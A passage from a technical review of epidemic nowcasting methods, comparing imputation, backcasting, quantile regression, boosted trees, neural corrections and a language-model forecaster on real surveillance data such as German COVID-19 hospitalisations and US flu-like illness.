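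Ten draws are enough to get the average about right, but they give only a rough value for B. If the true value is 315, an estimate from ten draws will usually fall between about 95 and 665, and the final standard deviation between 22 and 34. With 100 draws, the standard deviation will usually fall between 25 and 28.5. Single intervals based on ten draws could therefore be noticeably too wide or too narrow, although these errors would partly cancel when averaged over many weeks. Beesley and colleagues used ten draws with their simpler forecasting model, an ARMA model, which predicts each week from recent weeks and recent errors.

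Rubin's rules also summarise the forecast by a mean and a variance, which suits a roughly symmetrical distribution. But forecasts of case counts are usually skewed, with a long upper tail. The ARMA model described the logarithm of cases, which is less skewed. The forecaster can avoid the issue by simulating many futures from each completed series, pooling them, and using the pool's percentiles as the forecast intervals.

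De Salazar and colleagues pooled their results this way when they estimated the reproduction number in Madrid and Murcia. They filled in the missing dates of first symptoms 100 times. Each time, they drew the mean and spread of each day's reporting delay from normal distributions with standard deviations equal to the standard errors of those estimates, then drew the dates. They ran NobBS on each completed series, kept 10,000 samples per day from each run, and pooled the samples to find the median and 95% interval. They then calculated the reproduction number from the samples. A random 100 of the 10,000 gave materially the same result, so this last stage needed far less computing than the nowcasts.

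As expected, the intervals were widest in the earliest analysis of Madrid, when more than half of the dates were missing, and narrowed as the records became more complete. But this procedure carries forward only the errors that the earlier stages allow for. De Salazar and colleagues found that their nowcasts could still be biased when many dates were missing and case numbers changed suddenly near the end of the series.

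### One draw per iteration

Fitting the forecasting model once for each completed series can take too long if the model is slow. Many Bayesian models offer a faster way because their software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves through plausible parameter values one step at a time and records them. At each step, Beesley and colleagues have the software draw a new final count for every incomplete week from the truncated normal distribution, then update the model's parameters as though those counts were real.

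Inferno, a Bayesian forecasting model, ran for 2,500 steps to let the algorithm settle and then for another 2,500 that were kept. One run therefore covered 2,500 versions of the recent counts, compared with ten for the ARMA model. Rubin's rules are unnecessary because the recorded forecasts already vary with the drawn counts. However, the parameters move only a limited distance in each step. If they adjust too slowly to each new set of counts, the forecasts will respond mainly to the average of the draws and be somewhat too narrow.

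The draws still depend only on the published count and the share. In a joint model, the epidemic's trend also informs the draws. If the trend implies an expected 200 cases for week 7 and reporting is 40% complete, a joint model with Poisson counts would draw the missing reports from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 120. The truncated normal does not use the trend and centres the missing reports on 126.

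Using the trend would make the draws more precise. In the earlier calculation, it cut the standard deviation for week 7 from 17.7 to 13. Imputation gives up that precision, which probably helps explain why its intervals were too wide in a simulation by Beesley and colleagues, where reporting was constant and more than 95% of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. But because imputation doesn't use the trend, a forecasting model that is slow to detect a turning point cannot pull the final counts towards its predictions.

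### Drawing from past revisions

The truncated normal derives its spread from a theory about how reports arrive. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, instead based the spread on earlier revisions. They worked on US flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes as a percentage of all doctor visits, weighted by state population. Late reports change both the number of flu-like visits and the total number of visits, so the percentage can move either way. The first figures tend to be too low early in the season and too high towards the end, so a single reported share for each lag can't describe both.

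The method works with the residual, the final percentage minus the published one. It has five steps.

1. For each week of the current season, it collects past revisions at the same lag. A figure published two weeks ago is compared only with other figures that were two weeks old.
2. It gives more weight to past revisions that started from a similar percentage, and to those from a similar time of year.
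3. It draws one revision at random according to these weights and adds a little noise, so that the result does not have to match a past revision exactly.
4. It adds the revision to the published figure and moves on to the next week, from the start of the season to the newest figure.
5. It repeats the process a few thousand times. Each repetition gives a complete version of the season so far.

Suppose the newest figure is 3.0% in January. The records contain a first report of 2.9% that later rose by 0.2 points, one of 3.3% that rose by 0.1, and one of 1.2% from October that fell by 0.1. The October revision gets little weight, so most draws for the newest week will be close to 3.1% or 3.2%. The calculation doesn't require revisions to be symmetrical or to grow in proportion to the figure, and they can be positive or negative.

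Each version of the past then goes into a forecaster that Brooks and colleagues call delta density. To simulate next week, it draws a change in the percentage from the same week of past seasons, giving more weight to seasons that were at a similar level, and adds it to the latest value. It then treats the result as an observation and simulates the following week, repeating this until the season ends. An extended version also matches past seasons on the latest weekly change and on how large the season has been so far. It also borrows changes from nearby weeks of the year, except around the winter holidays, when doctor visits follow an unusual pattern.

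In the extended version, a different draw for the newest week therefore changes both the level from which the forecast starts and the latest weekly rise or fall. The size of that rise or fall affects which past seasons the forecaster follows. If the published figures for the last two weeks are 2.8% and 3.0%, the season is rising by 0.2 points a week. A draw that raises only the newest figure to 3.3% increases the rise to 0.5 points.

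For forecasters too slow to run thousands of times, Brooks and colleagues produced a batch of futures from the average of the simulated pasts, then paired pasts and futures at random. This keeps the uncertainty about what has already happened, but each future no longer depends on the past it is paired with. Uncertainty about the newest week therefore has little effect on the forecast for the weeks ahead.

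### What the backcasts improved

Brooks and colleagues tested the extended forecaster on six seasons, from 2010/11 to 2015/16, for the United States as a whole and ten regions. They left out each season in turn and forecast it from the others. They gave the forecaster the final data, the data available at the time, or the data available at the time with simulated revisions.

They measured performance with the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome. Higher scores are better, and the maximum, zero, means the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 1. They divided the possible percentages into bins 0.1 points wide and cut off scores at −10 to limit the penalty when a forecast gave the outcome almost no probability.

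Simulating revisions made only a small difference to forecasts of the percentages one to four weeks ahead, and that difference could have been due to chance. The gains were larger for the season's start, peak week and peak height, particularly after these events had usually taken place. A forecaster who trusts the published figures may assign a probability of 1 to a given week having been the peak. If a revision of 0.1 points then makes another week the highest, the forecast gave the correct week a probability of zero and scores −10. With simulated revisions, some versions of the past have the peak in that other week, so it keeps a reasonable probability.

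These results show that when data are nearly complete, imputation mainly helps with questions that depend on comparing two similar weeks, because a tiny revision can change the answer. It barely helps a forecast of next week's flu-like illness, since the first reports are already close to the final figures. Part of the gain comes from the narrow bins, and Brooks and colleagues note that wider ones would probably reduce it. Their error bars are rough because forecasts from the same season tend to succeed or fail together.

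In the doctoral thesis *Pancasting*, Brooks (2020) repeated the comparison with several forecasters. The simulated revisions came from a quantile regression, which estimates percentiles of the final figure directly. The forecasters differed in how much of the simulated distribution they used. The table gives their average log scores.

| Forecaster | Use of the simulated pasts | Without backcasts | With backcasts |
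|---|---|---|---|
| Delta density, simple | All of them | −2.92 | −2.59 |
| Delta density, extended | All of them | −2.81 | −2.62 |
| Basis regression | A resampled set | −3.24 | −3.18 |
| Empirical futures | A sparse sample | −3.15 | −3.37 |
| Empirical Bayes | Their average, treated as exact | −4.65 | −5.01 |

For the simple delta density forecaster, the typical probability given to the outcome rose from 5.4% to 7.5%. The empirical Bayes forecaster, which fits reshaped versions of past seasons to the current one, did worse with the average of the simulated pasts than with uncorrected data. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because the forecaster treats uncorrected data as exact too. It may have done worse because many older figures are already final, and averaging the simulated revisions moves them slightly away from the right value. The forecasters differ in many other ways, so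 the table isn't a clean test of averaging, but it is consistent with much of the benefit coming from the spread of the draws.

The correction itself matters more where first reports are much less complete. Half of the time, the first published rate of laboratory-confirmed flu hospitalisations in the United States is about 50% of the final rate or less. Brooks found that backcasting removed almost all of the bias in these first reports and most of the bias in the combined model's one-week-ahead forecasts.

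The distribution used for the draws also affects the forecast. Brooks and colleagues extended each simulated past by one week that the agency had not yet published, using estimates based on faster data sources. When they drew this week's value from a normal distribution, the one-week-ahead forecasts scored worse than without the extra data, because large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. A distribution with much heavier tails improved the short-term forecasts.

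### Errors that neighbouring weeks share

The draws for each week can have the right spread and still give a poor forecast if they do not reproduce the correlation between weeks. Brooks explains that revisions to neighbouring weeks are related because their errors can share a cause. A large, slow provider may send in several weeks of data at once, or the agency may remove one provider's data from the whole season.

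Suppose the estimates for weeks 6 and 7 of the example, 200 and 210, each have a typical error of 10%. If one slow hospital causes both errors, the two estimates are too high or too low together, and the growth rate of 5% is nearly right in every draw. If the forecaster draws the errors separately, the growth rate has an error of about 14%. In some draws, cases then grow by 20% a week, and in others they fall by 8%. After four more weeks, 210 cases become about 430 at the higher rate and 150 at the lower. With shared errors, the range is only about 230 to 280.

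Separate draws for each week make the interval for a total too narrow, although they make the interval for the trend too wide. Weeks 5 to 7 have 590 cases in total, so a 10% error shared by all three weeks changes the total by 59. If each week has its own 10% error, the errors partly cancel and the total has an error of only 34. A hospital planning beds for patients from all three weeks would therefore underestimate the uncertainty in the total.

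Whether the weeks are drawn separately or together also affects the probability of events that depend on several weeks in a row. The flu season officially starts with the first of at least three consecutive weeks above a baseline. If each of three weeks has an even chance of ending above it, the probability of a start is one in eight when the weeks are drawn separately and one in two when they always move together.

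Shared errors can distort the trend. Suppose that, because of a holiday, the offices process only half of the reports due in week 7. The published counts for weeks 5, 6 and 7 become 144, 110 and 42, and rescaling gives 160, 157 and 105 instead of 180, 200 and 210. All three estimates are too low for the same reason, but the newest is low by half and the oldest by only 11%. A good set of draws has to include this pattern, so the forecaster can't just multiply every recent week by the same random number.

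The formula by Beesley and colleagues has no term linking one week to the next. That is correct for the chance arrival of individual reports, which is independent from week to week, but not for errors in the estimated share of cases reported so far. According to the baselinenowcast manual on RDocumentation, the package's default sampler also draws each element of the nowcast separately, though users can replace it with their own.

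Höhle and an der Heiden draw one complete delay distribution per repetition and use it for every recent day, which preserves the error from estimating the shares. In the example, a draw with a low share at lag 2 also lowers the shares at lags 0 and 1, so the estimates for all three weeks rise together. The method assumes constant delays, so it does not capture the effect of a holiday or a slow hospital.

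Brooks and colleagues instead simulate the weeks in order and define each draw as depending on the final value simulated for the week before. The three weights they list for past revisions (lag, published value and time of year) do not include the simulated value, so it isn't clear how much of the link between weeks their draws preserve. Because they work forwards, the draw for each week also ignores the published figures for later weeks. Brooks expects this to do little harm when noise is low, but a jump in week 7's figure can sometimes show that a late provider has started reporting, which would help to estimate week 6.

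A forecaster with a long archive could also draw whole sets of past errors. At the end of week 3 of the example, the published counts for weeks 1, 2 and 3 contained 91%, 69% and 39% of the final counts. At the end of week 4, those for weeks 2, 3 and 4 contained 90%, 71% and 41%. Applied to weeks 5, 6 and 7, the first set of shares gives 178, 202 and 214, and the second gives 180, 198 and 207. Each set keeps the errors of neighbouring weeks together, including any caused by a holiday. But four completed weeks provide only two such sets, and a system with a maximum delay of several months would need years of stored vintages to provide a useful number.

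## Can the size of revisions be learned directly from past data?

Joint models, and the formula that Beesley and colleagues use for imputation, start from an assumption about how reports arrive. A forecaster can instead fit a regression to past pairs of early and final counts and use it to predict the final count from the early one, without specifying a delay distribution. The regression can also include any other information that helps predict the revision.

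Weeks 1 to 4 of the example disease provide four such pairs: 38 and 100, 50 and 120, 55 and 140, and 65 and 160. A least-squares line through the logarithms of these counts, after adding 1 to each, has a slope of 0.90. Rescaling assumes a slope of 1, so it applies the same reporting factor to every count. With a slope of 0.90, the factor falls from 2.6 for a first report of 38 to 2.4 for one of 84, which lowers the nowcast for week 7 from 210 to 200. Four pairs are far too few to show that the slope differs from 1, but several hundred might be enough.

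A single line gives only a central estimate. To produce intervals, forecasters use quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each percentile of the final count. The lines differ because each is fitted with a different penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. For the 90th percentile, underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily per unit as overestimates, so only about 10% of outcomes fall above the fitted line.

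### Predicting the count at a fixed lag

Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, apply this approach to daily and weekly data. They call their method Delphi-RF, after the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. It predicts the count at a fixed lag L, which serves as the maximum delay:

Q_q[ log(N_t(L) + 1) ] = b_0 + b_1 · log(Ñ_t(d) + 1) + b_2 x_2 + … + b_10 x_10

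Q_q is the quantile at level q, such as 0.9, and Ñ_t(d) is the average of the latest published counts for day t and the six days before it. The logarithm makes the model multiplicative, and adding 1 allows for zeros. The other nine features describe

- the weekday of the event and of the report, sorted into Monday, weekend and other days,
- whether the report falls in the first week of a month,
- the latest published level for one day and one week earlier,
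- how much the agency has already revised those two earlier figures since their first release.

The last group lets the correction respond to a change in reporting speed. If laboratories start to report faster, last week's first figure grows by less than usual, and the regression can lower its estimate for today before any final counts confirm the change. A pooled ratio reflects the change only once the affected weeks are complete.

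Tang and colleagues fit a separate regression for each quantile, location and lag or narrow group of lags. This produces many regressions with ten features each, so they add a lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero.

They also give more weight to past days that resemble the present:

w = exp( −γ · D_level · D_trend )

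D_level is the difference between the past and current levels on the log scale, and D_trend is the difference between their weekly changes. If cases are doubling every week now and a past period had half as many cases and no growth, both differences are log 2, or 0.69. With γ = 0.1, which worked well on most of the datasets, that period still gets a weight of 0.95, so the weighting is mild. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, a past period with exactly the current trend gets full weight even if its level was very different.

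A longer lag L brings the target closer to the final count, but the newest usable training example is then L days old. In many states, COVID-19 insurance claims for 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to settle. Tang and colleagues aim for a lag by which about 90% of reports have arrived, capped at 60 days. They chose 14 days for confirmed cases in Massachusetts, 45 for antigen tests and 60 for insurance claims. Even a perfect forecast of the 60-day claims count could therefore be about a tenth below the count 300 days after the event. They retrained the claims model only every 30 days, so just before retraining, its newest training example was about three months old.

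### Accuracy against uncorrected data

The table compares Delphi-RF with a baseline that uses the latest published seven-day average as the forecast. The scores are weighted interval scores on the log scale, where 0.12 corresponds to an error of roughly 13%.

| Data | Lag in days | Uncorrected | 180 days of training | 365 days of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, Massachusetts | 1 | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
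| COVID-19 insurance claims | 14 | over 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| COVID-19 share of insurance claims | 0 | over 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Share of antigen tests that are positive | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Tang and colleagues convert these scores to percentages with exp(WIS) − 1, which turns the 2.56 for Massachusetts into an error of about 1,189%. This means that the final count was typically about 13 times the first report. Measured the usual way, against the final count, the first report was about 92% too low.

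An uncorrected series is an easy baseline to beat. Multiplying every first report in Massachusetts by 13 would probably have removed most of the error without any regression. NobBS and epinowcast are stronger baselines, and Delphi-RF was competitive with them while running many times faster.

The gains were largest in the first few days. Most Massachusetts cases arrived within a week, which left little to correct after that. For the COVID-19 share of claims, errors were smallest when the weekly level changed by less than 25% and largest when the share was very low. Accuracy also fell in the Omicron wave, when reporting changed abruptly.

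Tang and colleagues tested which features matter by removing one group at a time and repeating the forecasts. The full model was generally the most accurate, but the useful features differed between datasets. For weekly dengue and flu-like illness, removing the current activity level reduced accuracy most, which is unsurprising because in the weekly model that feature is the reported count itself. For antigen tests, the seven-day average stabilised the forecasts, while the calendar features and the size of recent revisions added relatively little. In Massachusetts, some reduced models matched or slightly outperformed the full one at a few lags, because several features carry overlapping information.

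The test used data vintages, fitting the regression on each training date only to revisions published by then. But Tang and colleagues chose L after looking at how revisions unfolded over the whole record, and they excluded long periods of disrupted reporting from the claims and antigen data. A forecaster working live could do neither, so the scores are probably somewhat better than they would be in live use.

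### Proportions that can move either way

Many surveillance figures are proportions, such as the share of tests that are positive or the flu-like illness percentages that Brooks and colleagues worked with. These are hard to correct with a delay distribution because the numerator and denominator often become complete at different speeds.

Suppose a day will eventually have 1,000 insurance claims, 100 of them (10%) for COVID-19. If the first release contains half of all claims but only 30 of the COVID-19 claims, the published share is 30/500, or 6%, and is later revised up. If COVID-19 claims arrive faster than the rest and the release contains 60 of them, the share is 12% and is later revised down. A reporting triangle of new cases cannot describe these revisions, and a Poisson model does not apply to a percentage.

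A regression on past revisions needs no such triangle. Tang and colleagues replace log(y + 1) with

log(numerator + 1) − log(denominator + 1)

and keep the rest of the method. The fitted correction can raise or lower the published share, depending on how similar figures changed in the past. Correcting the numerator and denominator separately would also be possible, but the forecaster would then have to work out how the two errors are related before dividing one by the other.

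The transformation is unreliable for small numbers. Zero positives in 4 tests gives log(1/5), and zero in 99 tests gives log(1/100), although both shares are zero. Tang and colleagues note that their quantiles apply to the share itself only when the numbers of positives and tests are both fairly large.

### Quantiles without links between dates

Delphi-RF produces a set of quantiles for each date separately. For example, it might give a 90th percentile of 215 for week 6 of the example and 235 for week 7, but the output does not show whether a high value for week 6 tends to come with a high value for week 7. Backcast imputation requires this relationship, so the forecaster has to add it afterwards, for example from stored sets of past errors.

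Estimating each quantile with a separate regression can also produce inconsistent results, such as a 90th percentile below the 80th. Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*, prevent this by raising any quantile that falls below the one before it. Like baselinenowcast, their method predicts only the missing reports and adds them to the published count, which suits outbreak reports because they are rarely removed once published.

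### When most counts are zero

Xiang and Zhu replaced the straight lines with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds many small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can represent thresholds and combinations of features that the forecaster did not specify. They used official reports of avian influenza outbreaks in 115 combinations of country and host type (wild or domestic). Only 7.6% of the outbreaks eventually recorded for a week were in the database when that week ended.

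The boosted trees had a weighted interval score 18.5% lower than that of a Bayesian model with an explicit reporting delay. In a larger panel that included countries with few reports, the trees were 26.0% better for the countries that reported the most but 6.3% worse where there was almost no reporting history. A neural network that included the reporting delay was 6.9% worse overall than the Bayesian model, so greater flexibility alone did not help.

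Much of the trees' advantage came from cases where the final count was zero. These made up 86% of the cases scored, and the Bayesian model gave zero too little probability. When Xiang and Zhu raised that probability, using weights estimated from earlier years, the Bayesian model's score fell from 0.2145 to 0.1741, almost the same as the trees' 0.1748. They made this adjustment after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that modelling the delay explicitly was not why the Bayesian model had done worse.

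The trees' 80% intervals were also too narrow in the most important cases. When at least one outbreak eventually appeared, these intervals contained 71% of the outcomes, compared with 79% for the original Bayesian model.

Xiang and Zhu used the date of each outbreak's first report to rebuild 78 weekly vintages of the data. These were close to what an analyst would have seen at the time, but they included any later corrections to outbreak start dates, because the database keeps only the latest version of each date.

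### Correcting the forecast instead of the count

A forecaster can also leave the recent counts alone and learn how revisions affect the finished forecast. In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) did this with an early neural network that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states. They also collected 20 other signals, including hospital admissions, testing, mobile phone movements and symptom surveys. For half of these signals, the first value differed from the final one by an average of 32% or more.

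The method has four steps.

1. It compares the revision histories of all signals in all states and links those that followed similar paths.
2. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, summarises each signal's revisions and shares information between linked signals.
3. A separate recurrent network summarises the forecasting model's past predictions alongside the first and revised death counts.
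4. A final network combines the summaries into a correction γ between −1 and 1, and multiplies the forecast by 1 + γ.

If a model forecasts 200 deaths and γ is 0.1, the corrected forecast is 220. The correction works with any forecasting model because it uses only the model's past output.

Across five leading models, the corrections reduced the average absolute error by 6.9%. They improved the combined forecast of the national COVID-19 forecasting project, the strongest of the five, by 3.6–5.2%. These gains are modest, probably in part because first reports of deaths differed from the final figures by only about 5% on average. Networks without revision data usually made the forecasts worse, which is good evidence that the gain came from the revisions and not simply from correcting each model's usual bias.

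Kamarthi and colleagues tested the method on vintages of the data, which they had saved every week since April 2020. For each week, they retrained the networks from scratch on the data available then. They tuned the settings on the summer of 2020 and reported results for the first half of 2021. However, they date their final death counts to February 2021, so it is unclear how settled the later counts were. The method also corrects a single number, so it gives no uncertainty interval.

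### Machine learning with a delay distribution

Machine learning can be combined with a delay distribution. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, keep a Poisson model for the number of cases and a set of probabilities for the delays. They use machine learning only to replace the regressions that link both to features such as age, region and holidays.

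Expectation–maximisation is a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are missing. In the expectation step, the algorithm fills each empty cell of the reporting triangle with its expected value under the current estimates. For week 7 of the example, an expected total of 210 and delay fractions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 63, 42 and 21 cases still to come. In the maximisation step, it refits the case model and the delay model separately to the completed table. It then repeats both steps with the new estimates until the estimates settle.

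Ordinary regressions improve with every cycle, but machine-learning models may not. When Wilsens and colleagues trained new models in each cycle, the fit fluctuated. They solved this for boosted trees by adding new trees to the existing model. For neural networks, they started each cycle with the previous cycle's weights, which reduced the fluctuations but did not eliminate them.

They applied the three versions to COVID-19 cases in Argentina, training on 133,157 cases with symptoms up to 1 October 2021 and testing on the next 171,384. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 524,863 for boosted trees, 566,421 for ordinary regression and 585,407 for neural networks. For a typical case, the trees gave the actual delay about 27% more probability than the regression did.

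For this test, Wilsens and colleagues split a list of individual patients once, by date of first symptoms, instead of using published vintages. They scored how well each version predicted the delays of patients who were all known to exist, and did not compare total counts with those of other nowcasting methods. A good delay model should improve such totals, but the test did not measure by how much.

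One of their simulations also shows a danger of adding features. The last two days of the simulated data were the last day of one month and the first of the next. Few cases from those days had been reported yet, and the algorithm attributed the low counts to the turn of the month, so it filled in too few missing cases. Boosted trees partly avoided the error, but ordinary regression and neural networks did not.

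### Reporting context in a language model

Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, add information about the reporting system to the forecasting model. Their method, EpiMap-LLM, uses a language model whose parameters stay fixed during training. A smaller network turns the case series into vectors that the language model can process. Other trained vectors represent the reporting system, including whether it publishes daily or weekly and how it tends to revise its figures. The language model therefore receives no written reporting rules, and it produces no separate estimate of the final counts.

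The model's errors were 10.5–14.8% lower than the best competing model's on daily COVID-19 data and weekly US influenza hospitalisations. Removing the vectors for the reporting system raised the root mean squared error by 9% on the daily data and 33% on the hospital data, where revisions are larger. This suggests that the reporting context contributes to accuracy, but it's unclear from this experiment whether the vectors represent backfill or some other difference between the datasets.

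Hu and colleagues mention using unrevised data for only one test, which measured whether the models could predict a rise in hospitalisations of at least 20% over two weeks. EpiMap-LLM detected 72% of these surges, compared with 48% for the best competing model, and 69% of its warnings were correct, compared with 53%. They do not say that the main accuracy tests used only the data available at the time of each forecast, so those results are weaker evidence about live forecasting.

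The surge test also leaves out the most useful comparison, which is with models given rescaled counts. The competing models received the incomplete counts uncorrected, so they tended to treat late reporting as a decline in cases. Dividing the newest counts by the reported share might have closed much of the performance gap with almost no extra work. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with nowcasting methods or test its uncertainty estimates.

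## Which correction has performed best on real surveillance data?

No method has performed best on every dataset. In tests on real data, almost any sensible correction gave better estimates than the published counts, but the ranking of the corrections depended on the disease, the length of the reporting delays and the measure of error. Most researchers scored only nowcasts, which is a narrower test than forecasters need. A handful scored forecasts of later weeks, where errors in the estimates of recent cases combine with uncertainty about the future.

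### Eight teams in Germany

Researchers usually test nowcasting methods on old data, when they have time to deal with its oddities. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes a live test, the German COVID-19 Nowcast Hub. From 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight teams (six academic, one from the Robert Koch Institute and one from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*) submitted daily estimates for that day and the 28 days before it. The organisers registered the scoring rules in advance, so they could not later choose a measure that favoured a particular model.

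The teams estimated seven-day totals of COVID-19 hospital admissions. Germany counted each admission under the date a health office recorded the patient's positive test. The delays were therefore long, since a patient whose test was recorded on Monday and who entered hospital ten days later was added to Monday's figure. The first figure for a day contained 50–60% of the final number, and about 85% had arrived after two weeks. After 70 days, more than 3% were still missing.

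Germany used the first reported figure, uncorrected, to set the level of public restrictions, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 hospital admissions per 100,000 people. First figures were more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Hamburg. A first figure of 3 would therefore rise to less than 4 in Bremen and more than 6 in Hamburg.

The organisers compared every model with the uncorrected figures. Averaged over all 29 days, the weighted interval score (WIS) was about 80% lower for most models and about 90% lower for the best one, ILM. ILM was the only model that also used the number of confirmed cases. It estimated the probability that someone who tested positive would later enter hospital, and used this to predict the admissions still to come.

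ILM also allowed for delays of up to 84 days, while most other teams stopped at about 40. The shorter limit did little harm to estimates for the newest days but a lot to those for older ones. If the final count is 1,000 and 5% of admissions are reported after day 40, a model that stops at 40 days will estimate about 950. On the first day its interval might run from 800 to 1,100, but two weeks later it might have narrowed to between 930 and 970, which excludes the final count. In the hub, coverage fell for older days in most models, and for some models the intervals 28 days back contained only a few of the final counts.

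Only ILM and a simple multiplication method from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the forerunner of baselinenowcast, had intervals that came close to the stated coverage. Both based their intervals on the errors of their own past nowcasts. The other six used model-implied uncertainty or past revisions, and all were overconfident. When the team behind one of these six later switched to past nowcast errors, its scores and coverage improved, though its intervals were still too narrow.

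After the live test, the organisers reran two models to see how much the maximum delay mattered. With 80 days instead of 40, the multiplication method came close to ILM's live scores across age groups. With 42 days instead of 84, ILM did slightly worse nationally and about the same across age groups. A long maximum delay evidently helped, but ILM's advantage must also have come from using case numbers. The teams made these changes after seeing the results, so the reruns are weaker evidence than the live scores.

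An average of all the teams' submissions gave the best nowcasts for the newest days, which matter most to a forecaster. It led for the last four days at national level, the last seven across age groups and the last twelve across states. It almost never ranked near the bottom.

Every method had trouble when reporting changed suddenly. In mid-November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most models underestimated admissions. In January 2022, Bremen deleted a batch of apparently faulty records, so earlier nowcasts turned out too high. ILM overestimated admissions for several weeks that winter because it assumed that a constant share of infected people needed a hospital bed, while the milder Omicron variant had lowered that share.

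### The simple method, repaired

Although it was simple, the Karlsruhe method narrowly had the best overall score across the 16 states in the hub. Its central estimates were poor, partly because it ignored weekday patterns in reporting, but its realistic uncertainty intervals made up for them.

It achieved this despite the coding error that Johnson and colleagues later repaired. They reran the repaired version only nationally and by age group, so it isn't known how much further ahead it would have been across states. They argue that separate weekday estimates and more training data would have brought it close to the hub's best model. That is plausible, but they measured these gains afterwards, whereas the other teams had worked in real time.

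The two studies also judged the method against different final counts. The hub's organisers used the figures published on 8 August 2022, at least 100 days after each nowcast. Johnson and colleagues used the figures available 40 days after each nowcast and left out any admission with a delay of more than 40 days. The method's maximum delay was also 40 days, so the late admissions that had lowered its coverage in the hub did not affect the newer test, which probably explains much of its good coverage there. The hub's less favourable result is the better guide for a forecaster who needs the count after three months.

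### Norovirus in England

Norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea, has much shorter reporting delays. In *An application of nowcasting methods*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied laboratory-confirmed cases in England in the winter of 2023/24. Most reports arrived within a week, and about 20% of each week's cases were missing when the week ended. Each model made 19 nowcasts, one every Sunday from 5 November to 10 March, estimating the final count for each of the last seven days.

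Their best method was a generalised additive model, which adds together a smooth curve for the number of cases over time, another for the delay, and effects for the weekday the laboratory took the sample and the weekday the report arrived. Like epinowcast, it is a joint model.

Johnson and colleagues added baselinenowcast to the comparison. The table gives each method's WIS relative to baselinenowcast's, so a value below 1 means the method scored better than baselinenowcast.

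| Method | Relative WIS | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised additive model | 0.65 | 91% |
| epinowcast | 0.89 | 88% |
| baselinenowcast | 1.00 | 90% |
| Last week's counts, repeated | 2.29 | no intervals |

The additive model's lead came mostly from Sundays, the newest and least complete day, for which baselinenowcast gave very wide intervals. From Monday to Thursday the two performed about equally well, and baselinenowcast beat epinowcast. The more elaborate models therefore add little once most of a day's reports have arrived.

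The 11% gap between epinowcast and baselinenowcast is about the same size as the 12% national improvement from fixing the coding error in the German method. Differences of this size may come as much from how a method was set up or programmed as from the method itself. In this test, epinowcast had a maximum delay of 7 days and the additive model had one of 14 days. Mellor and colleagues' version of epinowcast also had no term for the weekday of the report. They chose the settings using four earlier weeks, which was fair but left little data for tuning.

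The same study also tested a Bayesian structural time series model, which describes a series by its level, slope and weekly pattern. The model ignored the incomplete last seven days and forecast them from older data. Its daily WIS was 4.57, about twice the 2.29 of the additive model, the best method that used the partial counts. Epinowcast scored 3.03, and repeating last week's counts scored 7.73. Adding data on symptoms that people had entered into a national online health service raised the structural model's score to 10.28, worse than repeating last week's counts.

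### Accuracy and running time

Tang and colleagues compared their regression method, Delphi-RF, with NobBS and epinowcast on four sets of counts. On daily COVID-19 data from Massachusetts and from insurance claims, Delphi-RF was consistently more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as epinowcast. On weekly dengue cases in Puerto Rico, it was competitive with both. On weekly counts of flu-like illness in the United States, it performed best on first reports, while epinowcast did better on counts more than three weeks old. By then every method's error was below 2.5%, too small to matter in practice.

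The larger differences were in computing time. The table gives the average number of seconds for one location and one date on a desktop computer.

| Data | Delphi-RF, training | Delphi-RF, forecasting | NobBS | epinowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, Massachusetts | 6.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 406 |
| COVID-19 insurance claims, all states | 23.7 | 0.8 | 96 | 2,387 |
| Dengue, Puerto Rico | 6.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 65 |
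| Flu-like illness, United States | 2.0 | 0.1 | 6 | 18 |

These averages imply that nowcasting insurance claims for 50 states, one after another, would take about 20 minutes with Delphi-RF, 80 minutes with NobBS and 33 hours with epinowcast. Only epinowcast is too slow for a daily nowcast, and an agency could shorten its run time by running states on several computers at once. Tang and colleagues write that NobBS would also need more than two days, but their averages for the 180-day window don't support this.

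They also describe Delphi-RF as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. This is true of the comparison with epinowcast on daily data, but Delphi-RF is only 1.2 to 4 times faster than NobBS if training time counts. The gap is much larger if a forecaster trains Delphi-RF once a month and reuses it every day, because it then needs less than a second per state, while NobBS must be refitted for every nowcast.

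Running time doesn't matter for a single weekly national series, since even epinowcast took 18 seconds. It becomes important with many locations, or when a forecaster repeats an analysis for hundreds of past dates. Mellor and colleagues report a similar contrast, with about 10 seconds for their additive model and 10 minutes for epinowcast.

Tang and colleagues designed Delphi-RF, one of the three methods, and they limited the training window to 180 days because the slower methods could not handle more. Delphi-RF improved in some states with a longer window, so the limit probably hurt its results. They also scored errors on a log scale, which gives small states as much weight as large ones. The German hub scored errors in numbers of patients, so large states dominated. A method's ranking could therefore differ between the two scales.

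### Why a better nowcast may barely improve the forecast

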